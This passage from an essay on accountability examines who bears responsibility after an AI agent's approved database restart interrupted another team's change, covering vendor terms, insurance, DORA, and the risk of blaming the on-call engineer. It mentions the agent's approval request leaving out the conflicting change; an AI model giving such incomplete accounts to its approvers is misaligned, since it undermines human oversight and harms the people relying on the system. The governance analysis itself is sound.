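| Vendor | What its approval requests can show | Why the request left out the other team's change |
| Board | Whether it receives reports on what agents may do | Whether it asked about agents with access to the payment database |

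Legal responsibility follows this table more closely than the log. Customers would normally claim against the company, which could recover little from the vendor under standard terms. A cyber policy with an eight-hour waiting period would pay nothing for the lost income. If the company were a British bank, its regulator would ask what the senior manager for technology had done to prevent such a failure. Under DORA, the management body would bear ultimate responsibility.

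Inside the company, though, the engineer could easily take the blame. A manager who wants to close the investigation can show who approved the restart and when, but it isn't obvious who was responsible for the missing check. If the company dismissed the engineer and changed nothing else, the next person on call could approve the same restart.

The judgement would be different if the request had plainly warned that a restart would interrupt a change to the database. An engineer who had time to read that warning and was free to refuse would bear a real share of the responsibility. The company would still have to explain why it allowed the agent to request the restart.

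If the agent had restarted the database without approval, investigators would probably have started with the rule that permitted the restart and the people who wrote it. Removing an approval step that gives the approver no real control can therefore make it clearer who is answerable, but only if the company has already decided who is responsible for the rule. Otherwise, the blame may shift to the most junior person who edited it.
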